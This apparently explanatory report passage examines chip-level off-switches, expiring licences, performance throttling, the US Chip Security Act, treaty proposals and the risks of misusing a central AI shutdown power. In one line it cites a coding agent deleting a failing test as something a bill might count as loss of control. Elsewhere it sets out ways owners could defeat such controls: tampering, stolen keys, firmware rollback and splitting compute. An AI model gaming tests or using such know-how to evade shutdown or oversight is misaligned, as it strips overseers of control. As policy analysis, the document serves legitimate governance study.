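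Suppose two groups of chips have to exchange 100 gigabytes of updates. The H100's fastest links carry about 900 gigabytes per second, so the exchange would take about a ninth of a second. At one gigabyte per second it would take 100 seconds, which is too slow for a training run that exchanges updates every few seconds.

But a link limit would barely slow a training run that rarely exchanges updates. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1, which were spread across several countries, synchronised once every 38 minutes, so a 100-second pause each time would add only about 4% to the training time. It is unclear whether such methods can produce frontier models, but they are improving. Ansari found no study of which speed limit would block frontier training and still permit ordinary scientific computing. A link limit would also do little to stop a finished model that fits within one approved group,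 so it is a poor tool for shutting down an agent that is already causing harm.

### How a chip licence works

A chip operating licence is a digitally signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip slows down or stops. Intel has used a similar idea commercially, selling processors with features that customers could unlock for a fee. In a scheme from the research organisation RAND, firmware would cut an AI chip to 1% of its normal performance when the licence ran out, so an hour's work would take more than four days.

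The signature relies on a pair of keys. The authority keeps a private key secret and uses it to sign permissions. The chip contains the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. In the version that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out, the cycle has five steps:

1. The chip starts with an allowance of zero and generates a fresh random number.
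2. The owner sends this number to the authority.
3. If the authority approves further use, it signs a licence tied to that number and sends it back.
4. The chip checks that the signature is genuine and that the number is the one it issued.
5. If both checks succeed, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance. It counts the allowance down as it works, and stops at zero unless a new licence has arrived.

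The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. The chip requires a new number each time, and with about 3.4 × 10^38 possible numbers, the chance of a repeat is negligible even after trillions of licences.

A licensed chip stops when it doesn't receive regular permission to run, because an owner could easily block a command to stop by unplugging the network cable. Disconnecting the chip also cuts off its permission, so the design doesn't depend on reaching a hidden or disconnected machine. The chip is more like a train that brakes when the driver lets go of a handle than like a refinery, where safety systems halt a process when they identify hazardous conditions (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026, *AI Kill Switches*).

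The authority could attach conditions to its signature. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes requiring new chips to prove their location before they can function, which would make the location check a means of enforcement. According to Infobae, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

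Few plans for international agreements rely on licences yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight such plans. Seven would send inspectors to data centres, but only three include licences in firmware. Inspections are slower and more intrusive than firmware licences, but they don't require new chips.

### Outages and delays

If the authority's computers failed or a cable broke, chips would stop even though nobody had decided to stop them. To deal with this, Petrie proposes issuing licences that last for days and preparing other ways to deliver them, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site.

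A longer licence makes an outage less dangerous but a shutdown slower. Suppose a full allowance lasts three days of continuous work and the owner tops it up every day. The chip always has at least two days left, so it can keep working through a two-day outage. But if the authority decides to stop the chip just after a renewal, the chip can keep working for another three days. With a one-hour allowance, the chip would stop within an hour, but an hour-long failure of the authority's service would also stop every other chip.

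The delay can be even longer in Petrie's design, because the chip uses up its allowance only as it does work. An owner who used a chip one day in ten could make a three-day allowance last a month. The break-in at Hugging Face was over in about three days, so a licence of this length would have been too slow to stop it even if officials had known about the break-in at the start. Licences are better suited to dealing with an owner who defies an order for weeks or with chips that smugglers have diverted.

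In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, however much was left. After a regional blackout, every chip in a data centre would need a new licence before it could do any useful work, and the same blackout might have cut the connection to the authority. Officials could also use the reset to stop a building's chips at once and keep them stopped, by briefly cutting the electricity and then refusing new licences.

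Refusing a licence stops everything running on the chip, so the basic design is no more selective than cutting the power. A cloud provider may use the same chips for a dangerous model and a weather forecast on the same day. Petrie suggests that later versions might license only particular models or kinds of work.

### Thousands of switches on one chip

A licence check that firmware performs in one place is a single point of failure. Petrie proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" all over the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. It also performs a simple job the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data to the left or right. When its allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing that job and the chip's results become wrong.

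Under Petrie's design, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on each unlicensed chip without damaging the ordinary circuits next to them. This reverses the usual situation in security, where the defender has to block every attack and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, for example by a secret project with $1 billion to spend, so a few unlocked chips would not defeat its purpose.

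The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block may not be enough once designers add protection against tampering. Even if each block were ten times larger, 1,000 of them would use at most 0.5% of the chip's transistors.

A more awkward requirement is that the chip has to send out about 10 kilobytes of data each time it requests licences. Some of the most secure data centres have no connection to the outside world, and their operators would worry that a chip could leak secrets this way, because encrypted information looks the same as the random number in a request. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each renewing once a day, would send out about one gigabyte daily. At that rate a terabyte of model weights would take almost three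 years to leak, so the concern is more serious for small secrets such as passwords, which could leave in a single message.

The authority would also have to sign a very large number of licences. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each need two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. Computers can manage this, but no official could examine each request. People would have to decide which chips may run and leave the signing to an automatic system, so the safety of the scheme would depend partly on protecting that system.

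Petrie acknowledges other limits. A faulty block could stop a legitimate owner's chip, and thousands of extra circuits would complicate the chip's layout. Outsiders would have to inspect the design, the factory and the handling of keys before they could trust it. The leading chip designers would have to cooperate, and new hardware takes years to reach the market. The design uses standard components, so engineers could probably build it. But nobody has made such a chip or tested one against a physical attack, so its resistance to tampering is still a prediction.

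### Slowing AI work on a running chip

In July 2026, Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani proposed a milder control in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They argue that a complete stop is too drastic when nobody is sure whether a system is dangerous. Their design would let an authority slow AI work to a chosen speed while the chip is running, and speed it up again later.

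The design restricts a chip's memory. AI models constantly move data between this memory and the processors, which sit idle if the data arrives late. The engineers simulated an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, compared ten ways of restricting it and chose four. Three act on the cache, fast memory that the whole chip shares, by reducing its size, delaying access to it or limiting how often it returns data. The fourth limits access to the smaller memory inside each processor core.

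They tested each control on the two phases of a language model's work: reading the user's prompt and producing the answer.

| Control at its strongest tested setting | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while answering |
|---|---|---|
| Cache at one eighth of its size | 80% | 3% |
| Cache delay eight times as long | 3% | 80% |
| Cache replies at one eighth of the rate | 66% | 19% |
| Core memory access at one eighth of the rate | 63% | 17% |

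No single control slows both phases by much, so an authority would probably need to shrink the cache and lengthen its delay together. At an 80% loss of speed, an hour's work takes five hours. The engineers found a similar pattern when they estimated the effect on three complete models (DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral).

The chip would respond almost immediately. The slowest control timed was the deepest cut to the cache's size, after which performance settled in about 80,000 clock cycles, or 57 microseconds at the A100's speed. The paper gives about 50 milliseconds, apparently a thousandfold error, but either would be fast enough. Each control would need at most about 11,000 extra one-bit storage cells, which is negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

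Ma and Forzani also ran six programs that don't use language models, including scientific calculations, graphics and format conversion. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the AI work. The control on core memory did the same, except on a physics simulation that also relies on that memory. By comparison, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

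These results are promising for a data centre that mixes AI with other work, but they come from a simulation of one older chip and six sample programs on default settings. A large scientific program that relies heavily on the cache could slow down as much as a language model. The controls also don't distinguish harmful AI work from harmless, so a hospital's model would slow down as much as a criminal's if both ran on the same chip.

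Slowing every chip in a system would give investigators time, but an operator with spare chips could make up for an 80% cut by using five times as many. The design also depends on a command reaching the chip, unless engineers learn to detect dangerous behaviour on the chip itself. An owner who blocked the command could keep running the chip at full speed, whereas a chip with Petrie's off-switch would eventually stop. A combined design could make the lower speed the default and require a licence for full speed, as in the RAND scheme.

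### How someone could defeat the controls

Physical tampering threatens controls built into chips more than it threatens most software controls, because the person trying to defeat the controls may own the hardware. The protections on current chips were not designed to resist tampering by the owner.

Nvidia built them mainly to keep cloud customers' data apart, and Ansari notes that they don't protect a chip from someone who can take it to a laboratory.

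But tampering is hard to do on a large scale. If a well-equipped laboratory needs a week to alter one chip, ten laboratories would need more than 19 years to alter 10,000. A government could afford to unlock a few chips for study, but unlocking enough for frontier training would be very expensive. Ansari therefore argues that chips don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as they make cheating cost more than compliance for companies and criminals, and leave evidence that inspectors can find if a government cheats.

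Stolen keys could do more damage. A thief with one chip's key could impersonate only that chip, while the authority's private key would allow a thief to license every chip set up to accept it. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring a quorum of independent key holders. Losing the authority's key would be as bad as having it stolen, because no chip could renew its licence. The authority would therefore also need secure backups in several places.

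Manufacturing faults, whether accidental or deliberate, are the hardest to contain because a design flaw or a hidden change at the factory would affect a whole production run at once. Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of security block on each chip, so that a flaw in one kind would not unlock the chip, and having inspectors take apart a sample of finished chips. A government with influence over a chip factory is probably a bigger threat to these controls than one that only has the chips.

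### How long uncontrolled chips would matter

Even a perfect off-switch built into new chips would not affect chips that people already own. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) explains that engineers can add location checks or licences to existing chips only if those chips already have suitable firmware. Some do, but an owner could refuse an update or try to go back to the older firmware, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges that the H100's protection against this is probably too weak.

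Uncontrolled chips would make up a smaller share of total compute as companies bought new chips with the control. Suppose total compute doubles every year, nobody retires a chip, and every new chip has the control. If all compute is uncontrolled at the start, the uncontrolled share falls to 50% after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. If compute doubles every D years, the uncontrolled share after t years is (1/2)^(t/D).

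The result depends heavily on how fast computing power grows. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the computing power of Nvidia's chips in use was doubling every ten months. If growth slowed, the old chips would matter for much longer.

| Growth in total compute | Uncontrolled after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 10% is uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months | 44% | 19% | 8% | 2.8 years |
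| Doubles every year | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 3.3 years |
| Doubles every 2 years | 71% | 50% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| Grows 20% a year | 83% | 69% | 58% | 12.6 years |

The assumption that no chips are retired is nearly right if only breakdowns are counted. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. But companies also retire working chips when newer ones use less electricity. If owners scrapped 20% of the old chips each year while total compute still doubled, the uncontrolled share after three years would be 6.4% instead of 12.5%. However, companies can also sell chips they no longer want, and the buyers may be harder to watch.

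The assumption that every new chip has the control is much less safe, because a country could make its own chips without it. If total compute doubled every year and only 80% of new compute had the control, 30% of the total would still be uncontrolled after three years, and the uncontrolled stock would have grown from 100 units to 240.

These calculations start when the first controlled chips go on sale, which may be years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and another four years to spread them widely enough. The length of the delay before sales begin matters more than most details of the controls' design. If compute doubles every year in the meantime, a two-year development period would leave four times as much uncontrolled compute as today, and a four-year period 16 times as much.

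The falling percentages can also give a false sense of safety. In the simplest case, the 100 uncontrolled units can still do everything after three years that they could do at the start. If they could train a frontier model then, they could train an equally capable one later, and probably a better one as training methods improved. A developer could also combine old chips with new, registered ones to push a training run above a legal limit without the regulator noticing. Chip controls could restrict systems that need far more compute than the world had when the controls arrived, but they would do little about models that the older chips can already train or run.

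## Making chip controls compulsory by law or treaty

Chip companies have little commercial reason to build an off-switch that their customers don't want, so a government that wanted one would probably have to require it. It could make the switch a condition of exporting a chip, selling it, or using it in a large data centre. A treaty could cover several countries, but they would first have to agree on who would control the switches.

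### Export, sale and operation

The United States already requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to many countries, so officials could make a chip control a condition of the licence. Exporters have no right to expect approval, so the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) does not count new licence conditions as a mandate on business. But an export condition would not affect chips that stay in the United States, including those American developers use there.

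Making the control a condition of sale, as the law does with seat belts in new cars, would cover those chips too. The rule would apply only to new chips, and customs officers would have to stop buyers from importing chips without the control.

A permit for large data centres could cover chips already in use. It might require operators to keep records, admit inspectors and install new firmware where the chips allow it. The US executive order of October 2023 required only reports, but its threshold is one way to define "large". Ansari gives that threshold as 10^20 operations per second, with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second. About 100,000 H100s provide that much computing at the precision developers commonly use for training. If the threshold applied to each site, a company could avoid it by splitting its chips between two sites.

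### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. As introduced, the bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate location verification on advanced AI chips before export. Exporters would have to promptly report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with. The department could also keep a register of each exported chip's location and user.

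The original text could have led to a kill switch, although it does not mention one. The commerce and defence secretaries would study further mechanisms, including ways to "modify the functionality" of chips acquired illegally. The Commerce Department would then have to require any that it considered appropriate. Firmware that slowed a smuggled chip to 1% of its speed would count as modifying its functionality.

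The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text and compares its deadlines with the earlier ones.

| Provision | Senate bill, May 2025 | House committee version, March 2026 |
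|---|---|---|
| First security mechanism | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| What it must do | Verify the chip's location | Help establish whether someone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Reporting rule | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Requiring those mechanisms | Commerce must, within two years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may, within two years of the study |

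If the committee's version became law in December 2026, exporters might not need a basic mechanism until December 2027 or a more advanced one until December 2030. Commerce could move faster, because these are maximum periods.

The committee also widened the definition of a security mechanism to include periodic audits at the buyer's site, so Commerce could accept a visit from an auditor instead of a signal from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, makes the good objection that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits. If a data centre has secretly sold 5% of its chips, an inspector who checks 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. But with enough warning, the operator could fill the gaps with relabelled machines. Requiring a signed report of identity from each sampled chip would make that harder.

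Neither version would give officials the power to shut down a chip. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 chips in a Malaysian data centre stop responding to location checks. Under the committee's version, the responsible company would have a reasonable time to repair the fault before reporting it. Commerce could then investigate, seek penalties or refuse the next shipment, but those 40 chips would keep working wherever they were.

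Supporters claim that the bill bans kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" them, but the passage it quotes says only that nobody may interpret the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) A manufacturer could still add a kill switch voluntarily, and a later law, such as the licensing bill that Representative Bill Foster plans, could require one.

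The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require ten extra full-time employees and cost the government $12 million up to 2031. Nvidia's own tracking service already covers at least 100,000 chips, or 10,000 for each of those employees. Commerce would therefore depend heavily on the companies to check their own chips and customers.

### The year-end defence bill

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in the annual defence bill. Unnamed sources quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said his was the last approval they needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published nor passed the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act had a good chance of becoming law, but its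 deadlines could still change.

The AI Overwatch Act would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Location checks would not prevent this access, because a company can rent a chip in Malaysia without moving it. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule with a similar aim. The act would also stop sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, according to Eastland, although Lau and colleagues described the ban on the most advanced chips as permanent. The third bill, the Match Act, would restrict the machines that make chips.

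Location checks also can't correct a bad licensing decision. By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which is now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later stopped sending the chips involved. If Tencent had received its chips, location checks would have confirmed only that they were where the licence allowed.

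The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March, calling its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November, Representative Foster said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet a chip-tracking mandate, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would make its tracking service compulsory for some foreign cloud providers.

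That announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for willing customers, but its performance against smugglers is still untested. Nvidia's requirement is also a voluntary safeguard, and the company had disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedures, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Nvidia's objection and China's questions

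On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator wanted an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", meaning hidden ways to reach or control the chip (Fortune, 2025). It mentioned American legislators who wanted tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were mature (China Daily, 2025). These were reasons for suspicion but not evidence that the H20 contained a backdoor, and Nvidia denied that it did.

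In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published in August, Nvidia argued that an off-switch in hardware would be a permanent flaw, giving hackers and hostile governments a single point to attack. It accepted optional software that users control, such as a phone's remote-wipe function. But it compared a compulsory kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake in case the dealer decides you shouldn't be driving.

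The comparison fits a remote stop command well, but it is a poor argument against a location check, which can't stop anything. Some American car lenders already install devices that prevent a car from starting if the borrower falls behind on payments. Buyers may accept such a control if they know about it and have few alternatives, though that doesn't make it safe or fair.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted telephone calls, while the government kept copies of the keys so that investigators could listen. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption but stop the government from listening by forging the data that gave investigators access. This was possible because the chip checked the data with a code that had only 65,536 possible values. Blaze's discovery is therefore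 better evidence that users can evade a compulsory control than that the control gives outsiders access. A separate risk was that someone could steal the stored keys and listen too.

### Whether a control would let outsiders in

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also applies the security objection to location checks. The risk depends on what a control must send and what it can do to the chip.

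| Control | What it sends | If an attacker steals the signing key | If an attacker cuts the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check | A signed reply from the chip | The attacker can impersonate that chip | The chip fails the check but keeps working |
| Expiring licence | A random number from the chip and a signed permission in return | The attacker can renew licences for chips that should stop | The chip slows or stops when its licence expires |
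| Remote stop command | A signed order to the chip | The attacker can stop every chip that accepts the key | The order doesn't arrive and the chip keeps working |

None of these controls needs access to a customer's data, so supporters can fairly reply that location checks are not spyware by nature.

Some security risks remain. Each control adds code that processes messages from outside, and a programming mistake in that code could give an attacker more access than the designers intended. Location verification would probably add relatively little code, because recent Nvidia chips can already sign reports about themselves. A licence would be more dangerous because the new code could stop the chip. A register of every exported chip would also be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services, even if it contained nothing about what the chips were computing.

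Attackers have stolen signing keys before. In 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and took two certificates it had used to sign software, which criminals soon used to disguise malware as Nvidia's. But Nvidia also signs the firmware for its chips, so a government that could compel it to sign an update might already be able to disable some of those chips. A formal off-switch would make that power more reliable and harder for owners to refuse. Nvidia's security objection is therefore strong against a remote stop command, moderately strong against a licence and fairly weak against a simple location check.

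### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Nvidia also warns that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". A buyer who fears losing access could choose another supplier, and the United States would then lose both the sale and its control over the chips.

The risk of a cut-off matters more to buyers who have good alternatives. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips that last four years and estimates a 2% chance each year that a government will cut them off for good. That is about an 8% chance over four years. If a cut-off destroys half the purchase price on average, the expected loss is about $39 million, or 4% of the price. A private company might accept that loss if the best alternative were much slower, but a defence ministry probably wouldn't, since it might lose the chips during a war, when it needed them most.

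China was already a shrinking market for reasons other than chip controls. According to Eastland, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026, but told investors to expect no further revenue. The commercial risk is therefore greater in countries such as India or the Gulf states, which might buy either American or Chinese chips. Buyers that switched to Chinese chips might still be exposed to foreign control, because they would have to trust a Chinese company and its government.

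Location checks could increase sales. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the United States could export chips more freely if it were confident about where they were going. The Senate bill would have Commerce recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips had the required mechanisms. A country that now waits months for a licence might gladly accept a location check. It would have much less reason to accept an off-switch that Washington controlled, especially after the June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline worldwide.

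### Agreements to limit frontier training

Several researchers have proposed sharing control between states. According to Ansari, Belfield proposed a secure-chips agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Ramiah and colleagues suggested a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on a chip's operations, licences that work offline and a register of chips.

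In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, published one of the most detailed draft agreements. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They would also move all but small groups of chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could watch how operators used them. People could keep using existing models.

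The ban would start at 10^24 training operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. Training Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 6 × 10^24 operations, so repeating it would be illegal. The draft would also prohibit research that helped developers build superintelligence or evade the agreement. The research ban would be much harder to enforce, because researchers can work on new training methods without a building full of chips.

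Groups of chips equivalent to up to 16 H100s could stay outside declared data centres. At half its theoretical speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10^14 operations a second, so 16 would need almost four years to perform 10^24 operations. But 100 such groups would need about two weeks if they could train together over the internet without losing speed. Inspectors would therefore have to track where chips went as well as visit large data centres.

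### What inspectors could check now

A complete halt would be easier to verify than a limit on training. If a data centre's chips are supposed to be off, high electricity use is evidence of cheating. If the operator may run existing models but not train new ones, inspectors need to know what the chips are computing. A declared site with 70,000 H100s could reach 10^24 operations in about eight hours, so a monthly visit might easily miss a banned run.

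Ansari considers billing records and rough monitoring of power use ready to deploy. Infrared images may also reveal the heat of undeclared data centres. None of these methods can reliably detect a small training run at a site busy with legitimate work. Continuous monitoring of network traffic could help, because training usually involves more communication between chips, but an operator might disguise the pattern.

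The controls that would help treaty inspectors most are among the least mature. These include trustworthy counts of a chip's operations and cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Scher and colleagues believe their draft agreement would be technically sufficient without waiting for such hardware. That is plausible for a strict agreement with constant access to sites, but much less plausible for one that allows extensive AI work and only occasional visits.

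Export law could help prepare for a treaty, because inspectors would need to know how many chips existed and who had bought them. Rehman notes that the committee's version of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a register. Making the register compulsory would be a cheap first step, though other countries might not trust an American list.

### Who would hold the switch

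The main obstacle to remote shutdown is that whoever controls it gains power over every country that depends on the chips. Remote locks already work across borders. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine. CNN reported that the machines ended up in Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. Most people would approve of that use, but a government that relied on foreign tractors could reasonably worry that someone might lock those too.

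Suppose that chips needed a new licence every week and that the United States and China each held a key for signing licences. If every licence required both signatures, either government could stop the other's data centres by refusing to sign. If one signature were enough, each could keep its own chips running, and neither would be restrained. The countries could give a third key to an international agency and let any two of the three holders renew a licence. The agency would then settle every disagreement between the two governments, so both would want control over its staff.

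Another possibility is a licence that could be renewed only for every chip in the world at once, as in the hardware pause proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. No country could then single out another's chips. But a worldwide stop would do more harm to a country that used more AI in its hospitals and armed forces, and less to one with a secret stock of uncontrolled chips.

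Governments could avoid foreign off-switches by agreeing that each would stop its own data centres and let the other send inspectors. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year without giving either a way to disable the other's missiles. Such an agreement would probably be easier to negotiate than shared chip licences, which may explain why inspections appear in more existing proposals. But inspectors can only report a violation, and the host government can expel them, as North Korea did in 2002. Chip licences would put more pressure on a country that broke the agreement because foreign governments could refuse to renew them, but countries would hesitate to accept them for the same reason.

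### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to control each other's systems. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents on 25 September 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments were due to hold another exchange by November.

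If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask Washington for help. This might help them find out sooner who was responsible. But the channel would not let China stop the agents, and US officials would still need a willing company, a court order or a new law to stop them. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in June 1963 let them exchange messages quickly in a nuclear crisis, but they had to negotiate limits on their weapons separately.

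## Errors and abuse of a central shutdown power

An official with the power to stop AI systems can err by stopping a safe system or by leaving a dangerous one running. Precautions against one error often make the other more likely. The official may also act in bad faith or defer too much to regulated companies, and an intruder may take over the shutdown mechanism.

Lawmakers want kill switches. In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, however, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that who would use the switch, what it would stop, and when using it would be justified all "remain dangerously unclear."

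The complaint about who decides applies better to the American bills as a group than to any one of them, because each bill gives the decision to someone different. H.R. 9917 names the secretary of homeland security, Senator Kennedy's bill leaves the decision to the company, and the proposed ban on superintelligence would give it to a new department.

Specifying in law what to stop is harder, because it differs from one incident to the next. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked.

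The bills are weakest on when a shutdown is justified. H.R. 9917 defines loss of control so broadly that a coding agent deleting a failing test might qualify. Officials would also face pressure to act. Klaassen and Frazier cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

### Stopping the wrong thing

In February 2011, investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security seized ten web domains in a child pornography case. One of them, mooo.com, was a shared domain where the public could set up their own sites. The seizure replaced about 84,000 unrelated websites, many of them personal pages, with a government notice about child pornography. The department reversed the seizure within about two days. A judge had approved the warrants beforehand without catching the error, probably because the judge heard only from the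 government.

H.R. 9917 would give its shutdown power to the same department. Thousands of companies may build products on a single model, so an official who stopped the whole model because one customer's agent had broken into a bank would repeat the mistake of 2011 on a larger scale. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause economic harm if someone used it "too aggressively or without clear standards".

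The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline is a less certain example of a mistake, because the two sides never agreed on how dangerous the reported weakness was.

### Waiting too long

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing changed it. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March.

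The FAA's closeness to Boeing may help explain the delay. The agency had long let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. A House committee found in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to supervise.

Nobody has yet documented an AI shutdown authority being captured by the companies it regulates, because hardly any such authorities exist. But capture is a risk, because a regulator would depend on developers for most of its information. H.R. 9917 would also let the secretary redefine each year which companies the law covers, which would give large developers a reason to lobby for a narrower definition.

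Officials who want to act may also have no quick way to do it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examined whether American authorities could cut the electricity to a system that had escaped its operator's control, and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. If the companies refused to help, officials would realistically have to go to court. Even then, on-site backup power might keep the machines running, as it did twice recently when data centres lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision.

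### Political and commercial misuse

Internet shutdowns are the best evidence of how governments use a shutdown power once they have one. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most since it began counting in 2016, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026). Business Standard's *India records 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, among top globally* (2026) reports that twelve took place during elections, in countries including Belarus, Tanzania and Venezuela. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that shutdowns rarely met the standards of legality, necessity and proportionality, according to allAfrica (2026).

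The comparison between internet shutdowns and AI shutdowns has limits. Stopping a model doesn't prevent people from phoning each other or publishing photographs of a protest, so it would be less useful to a government trying to silence its critics. Myanmar, which imposed 95 internet shutdowns in 2025, also lacks the independent courts that might restrain an American or British minister. India is a better comparison because it is a democracy with a powerful supreme court, and it accounts for 920 of the 2,102 shutdowns Access Now has recorded since 2016.

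The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the day after the company publicly refused its terms. The same day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and called its staff "leftwing nut jobs", according to The New Republic's *Who's Deciding Where the Bombs Drop in Iran?*

Rozenshtein reported that when the Commerce Department imposed its export order in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". Hegseth does not run the Commerce Department, so his post is weak evidence of its motives. But a company in Anthropic's position could reasonably worry that officials would use a general shutdown power to retaliate.

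Companies can also misuse an official's power. In November 2010 Homeland Security investigators seized Dajaz1.com, a hip-hop blog that the recording industry had accused of copyright infringement. The government kept the site for about a year and returned it without charging anyone. Court records released later showed that the government had secretly obtained extensions while it waited for the industry to evaluate the songs.

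An AI developer could report a rival's model as dangerous just before the model launches. Amazon, whose warning led to the June 2026 order, had no such motive, but officials would have had to take the same warning seriously from a competitor.

### Attacks on the switch

Some critics see the kill switch as the greater danger. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory kill switches would threaten the security of critical infrastructure. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar prediction in its title.

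Attackers have triggered emergency stops before. Polish trains brake automatically when their radios receive a sequence of three tones, with no check on who sent it. In August 2023 saboteurs with cheap radio equipment broadcast the tones and stopped about 20 trains in north-western Poland.

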